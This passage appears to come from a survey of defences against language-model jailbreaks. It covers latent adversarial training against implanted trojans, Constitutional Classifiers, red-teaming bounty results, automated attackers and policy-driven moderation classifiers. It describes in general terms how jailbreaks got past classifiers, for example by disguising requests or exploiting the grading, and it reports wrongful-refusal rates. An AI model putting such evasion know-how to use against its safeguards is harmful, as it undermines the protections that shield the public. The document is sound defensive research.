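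The method does not assume that real attackers can edit activations. Casper and colleagues reason that deeper layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a small change there may cause a failure that would otherwise require a rare prompt. But nobody can tell whether a given jailbreak produces activations within ε of h(x). There is no way to check distance between activations comparable to how Laidlaw and colleagues could check their perceptual distance against human judgements.

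Casper and colleagues first implanted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model give a chosen wrong output. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data with either latent or ordinary adversarial training. For text, the ordinary version perturbs word embeddings, the numbers that represent words at the network's input, instead of the words themselves, because gradients cannot adjust words directly. The percentages below compare how much each method enlarged the area under its curve of best trade-offs between clean performance and robustness.

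| Task and model | Test | Latent compared with ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | 18 ImageNet-UA attacks | 68% larger gain |
| | Trojans triggered by a patch | 68% larger gain |
| | Trojans triggered by a natural feature | 1.5% larger gain |
| Detecting descriptions of injuries, DeBERTa | Attacks written by people | 1.1% larger gain |
| | Trojans | 1.0% larger gain |
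| Text generation, Llama-2-7B | Undesirable text | About equal on one dataset, better on the other |
| | Trojans | Better on one dataset, worse on the other |

The large gains are all on images. The small differences on text are unsurprising, because word embeddings are early activations and the latent attack acted only three or four layers later.

Most networks saved during ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet were less robust to the 18 attacks than before that training, although some runs improved robustness. In the text generator, some settings of both methods strengthened the trojans.

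Latent training also requires choices that are hard to make in advance. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by comparing clean and robust performance across several layers, which requires some attack to test against. They found the method less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and could not offer a principled way to set ε. They did not test the method against jailbreaks.

### Narrow attacks and extra refusals

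A later version, targeted latent adversarial training, does address jailbreaks. The inner attack perturbs the model's activations to make a fixed harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to refuse under that perturbation. The developer must write down these harmful answers, so this version still needs part of the list that latent training was meant to avoid.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that this makes the training attacks too alike. Their alternative needs no target answer. It adds a set of directions v₁ to v_K to an early layer and measures the average change c_k that each causes in a deeper layer over a batch of harmful requests. The attack then maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix

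C = [ c₁, …, c_K ]

This quantity grows when the changes are large and when they point in different directions. The model learns to refuse harmful requests under all the perturbations and to keep its original answers to harmless ones.

Each cell below gives results for the original model, then after targeted training, then after the new method. Scores in the attack columns measure how far the model complied with harmful requests, and lower is better throughout.

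| Model | Average of six attacks | Code-based attack | Harmless requests refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5 → 8.6 → 3.7 | 23.3 → 19.9 → 6.3 | 5.6 → 21.5 → 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.6 → 4.5 → 3.5 | 22.3 → 19.2 → 8.3 | 10.0 → 38.4 → 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.0 → 11.1 → 4.7 | 25.9 → 22.8 → 8.9 | 1.2 → 4.7 → 4.2 |

Targeted training used no perturbations from any of the seven attacks, yet it worked well against six of them. It hardly worked against the code-based attack. It also nearly quadrupled wrongful refusals on Llama. These refusals were measured on a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the rates in everyday use would be much lower. The new method's training data included other requests from the same benchmark, which may have helped its results on that benchmark.

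The variety of perturbations seems to matter more than their number. In a separate test, training on the 64 most dissimilar directions protected Qwen about as well as training on all 512. Chen and colleagues caution that every such method, including theirs, explores only straight-line changes near the model's normal activations, while real jailbreaks probably cause more complicated ones.

### From written rules to training attacks

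The AI company Anthropic leaves its Claude models as they are and puts separate classifiers around them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how to train these from written rules:

1. The developer writes a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
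2. A language model without safety training writes questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Other programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak styles. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The examples train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

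The rules supply the labels, so people do not have to label each example. They also separate two parts of the threat model that image research usually treats together. The constitution defines what counts as harm, and the variations in step 3 define which forms of it the classifier learns to expect. A developer can change either part but must then generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

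Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts whose styles did not appear among the training variations. The classifiers reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to under 5%. They also increased refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The team set the blocking thresholds using its collection of jailbreaks, so new ones may succeed somewhat more often. Adding more kinds of variation to training generally improved detection, much as Chen and colleagues later found for perturbations of activations.

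People had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. No reported jailbreak got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this test is weak evidence about the practical version.

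### Cheaper classifiers that see the whole exchange

Further testing revealed attacks that worked because the output classifier evaluated answers without the questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save computation, they used a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one.

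The final version screens with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In the next table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

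| System | Added compute (older pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

The saving in computation is clear, but the ranking by robustness is less certain. Testers found only one serious jailbreak in the final system, too few to distinguish it from the two systems before it. At the rate of the system just above it, the expected number would have been about 1.7. Together, the three newer systems had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the two older systems, though the questions and rewards changed between tests.

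Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement seems to come from retraining and new thresholds.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but expert testers outside it found one with substantial effort and automated tools. The result depended on who was searching. Similarly, networks trained on one-step attacks failed when the attacker searched with many steps.

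Anthropic reported a more systematic comparison in October 2026. Its automated system attacked three generations of biological-weapons classifiers, using the same eight questions that human testers had faced between April and September. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human programmes ran for weeks to months. The comparison shows that human testing alone had overstated the classifiers' robustness, but not how often they fail, because Anthropic has not yet published success rates. Anthropic also states that it cannot promise any particular level of protection against future attackers.

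Developers can train against a newly discovered attack. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model with a new classifier after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles new techniques.

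### Classifiers that someone else trained

Many companies use an off-the-shelf moderation classifier instead of training their own. Its provider has already chosen the categories of harm and the training attacks, much as the maker of a robust image classifier has chosen its norm and budget. For example, Qwen3Guard lets users choose only between a strict and a loose mode, while *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets them choose, for each request, which of the available categories to check and how sensitive the check should be.

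Other classifiers take a policy written by the deployer as input each time they run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models of this kind, released in October 2025. The deployer supplies the categories, definitions and thresholds in plain language, and can change them without retraining the model. *SingGuard* (2026) comes with a default policy that the deployer can narrow, extend or replace. Its developers trained it on examples paired with different policies, changing the labels to match each policy.

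This flexibility makes the classifier's task harder. *LPG* (2026) points out that the classifier must now find the relevant clauses in a document that may be long and apply them correctly. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets still do better on complex tasks.

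Safeguards have also been slow, but newer systems are fast. *Jev-Guard* (2026) first picks the relevant rules from an editable tree of policies and then judges the content. It reached 93.7% accuracy on 7,033 test cases and took 240 milliseconds on average for both steps. The test cases were fixed, and an attacker who adapts to the classifier could lower its accuracy.

| Defence | Who defines harm | Who chooses the training attacks | What the deployer can change |
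|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | Whoever trains the model | The same party, through the layer, ε and any target answers | Everything, with access to the weights |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Whoever writes the constitution | The same party, through the variations and invented attacks | Everything, if the deployer trains them |
| Off-the-shelf classifier | Provider | Provider | Sometimes the categories or threshold |
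| Classifier that reads a policy | Deployer | Provider | Categories, definitions and thresholds |

A written policy lets the deployer define what counts as harm, but it does not change which attacks the classifier was trained against. The deployer can quickly forbid a new kind of content, but the classifier may still miss requests for it that are disguised in ways its training did not cover. The deployer should test the classifier on both plain and disguised requests, and fine-tune it if it misses either kind.

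### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Unlike norm-bounded attacks on images, jailbreaks have no allowed sets to compare, so "unforeseen" can only have its looser meaning of "not used in training". Any claim that a test attack was new depends on a judgement about whether it counts as the same style as the jailbreaks used in training.

A norm budget is also meant to keep the correct label the same, but a reworded request may no longer ask for anything harmful, so testers have to grade the answers. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants in the prototype's test had mainly exploited the grading, using innocuous rewordings and very long answers.

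Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49.0% with the other. An attacker who changes a few pixels to fool an image classifier faces no similar loss. The goal of an attacker using a language model is also harder to reach, because a dangerous project may require many correct answers, while one wrong label is enough to defeat an image classifier.

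A company that runs its own model can also look for misuse after the model has answered. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude judge each conversation right after its reply. On Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the most serious ones. These figures exclude harm that both methods miss. Since June 2026, the method has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.
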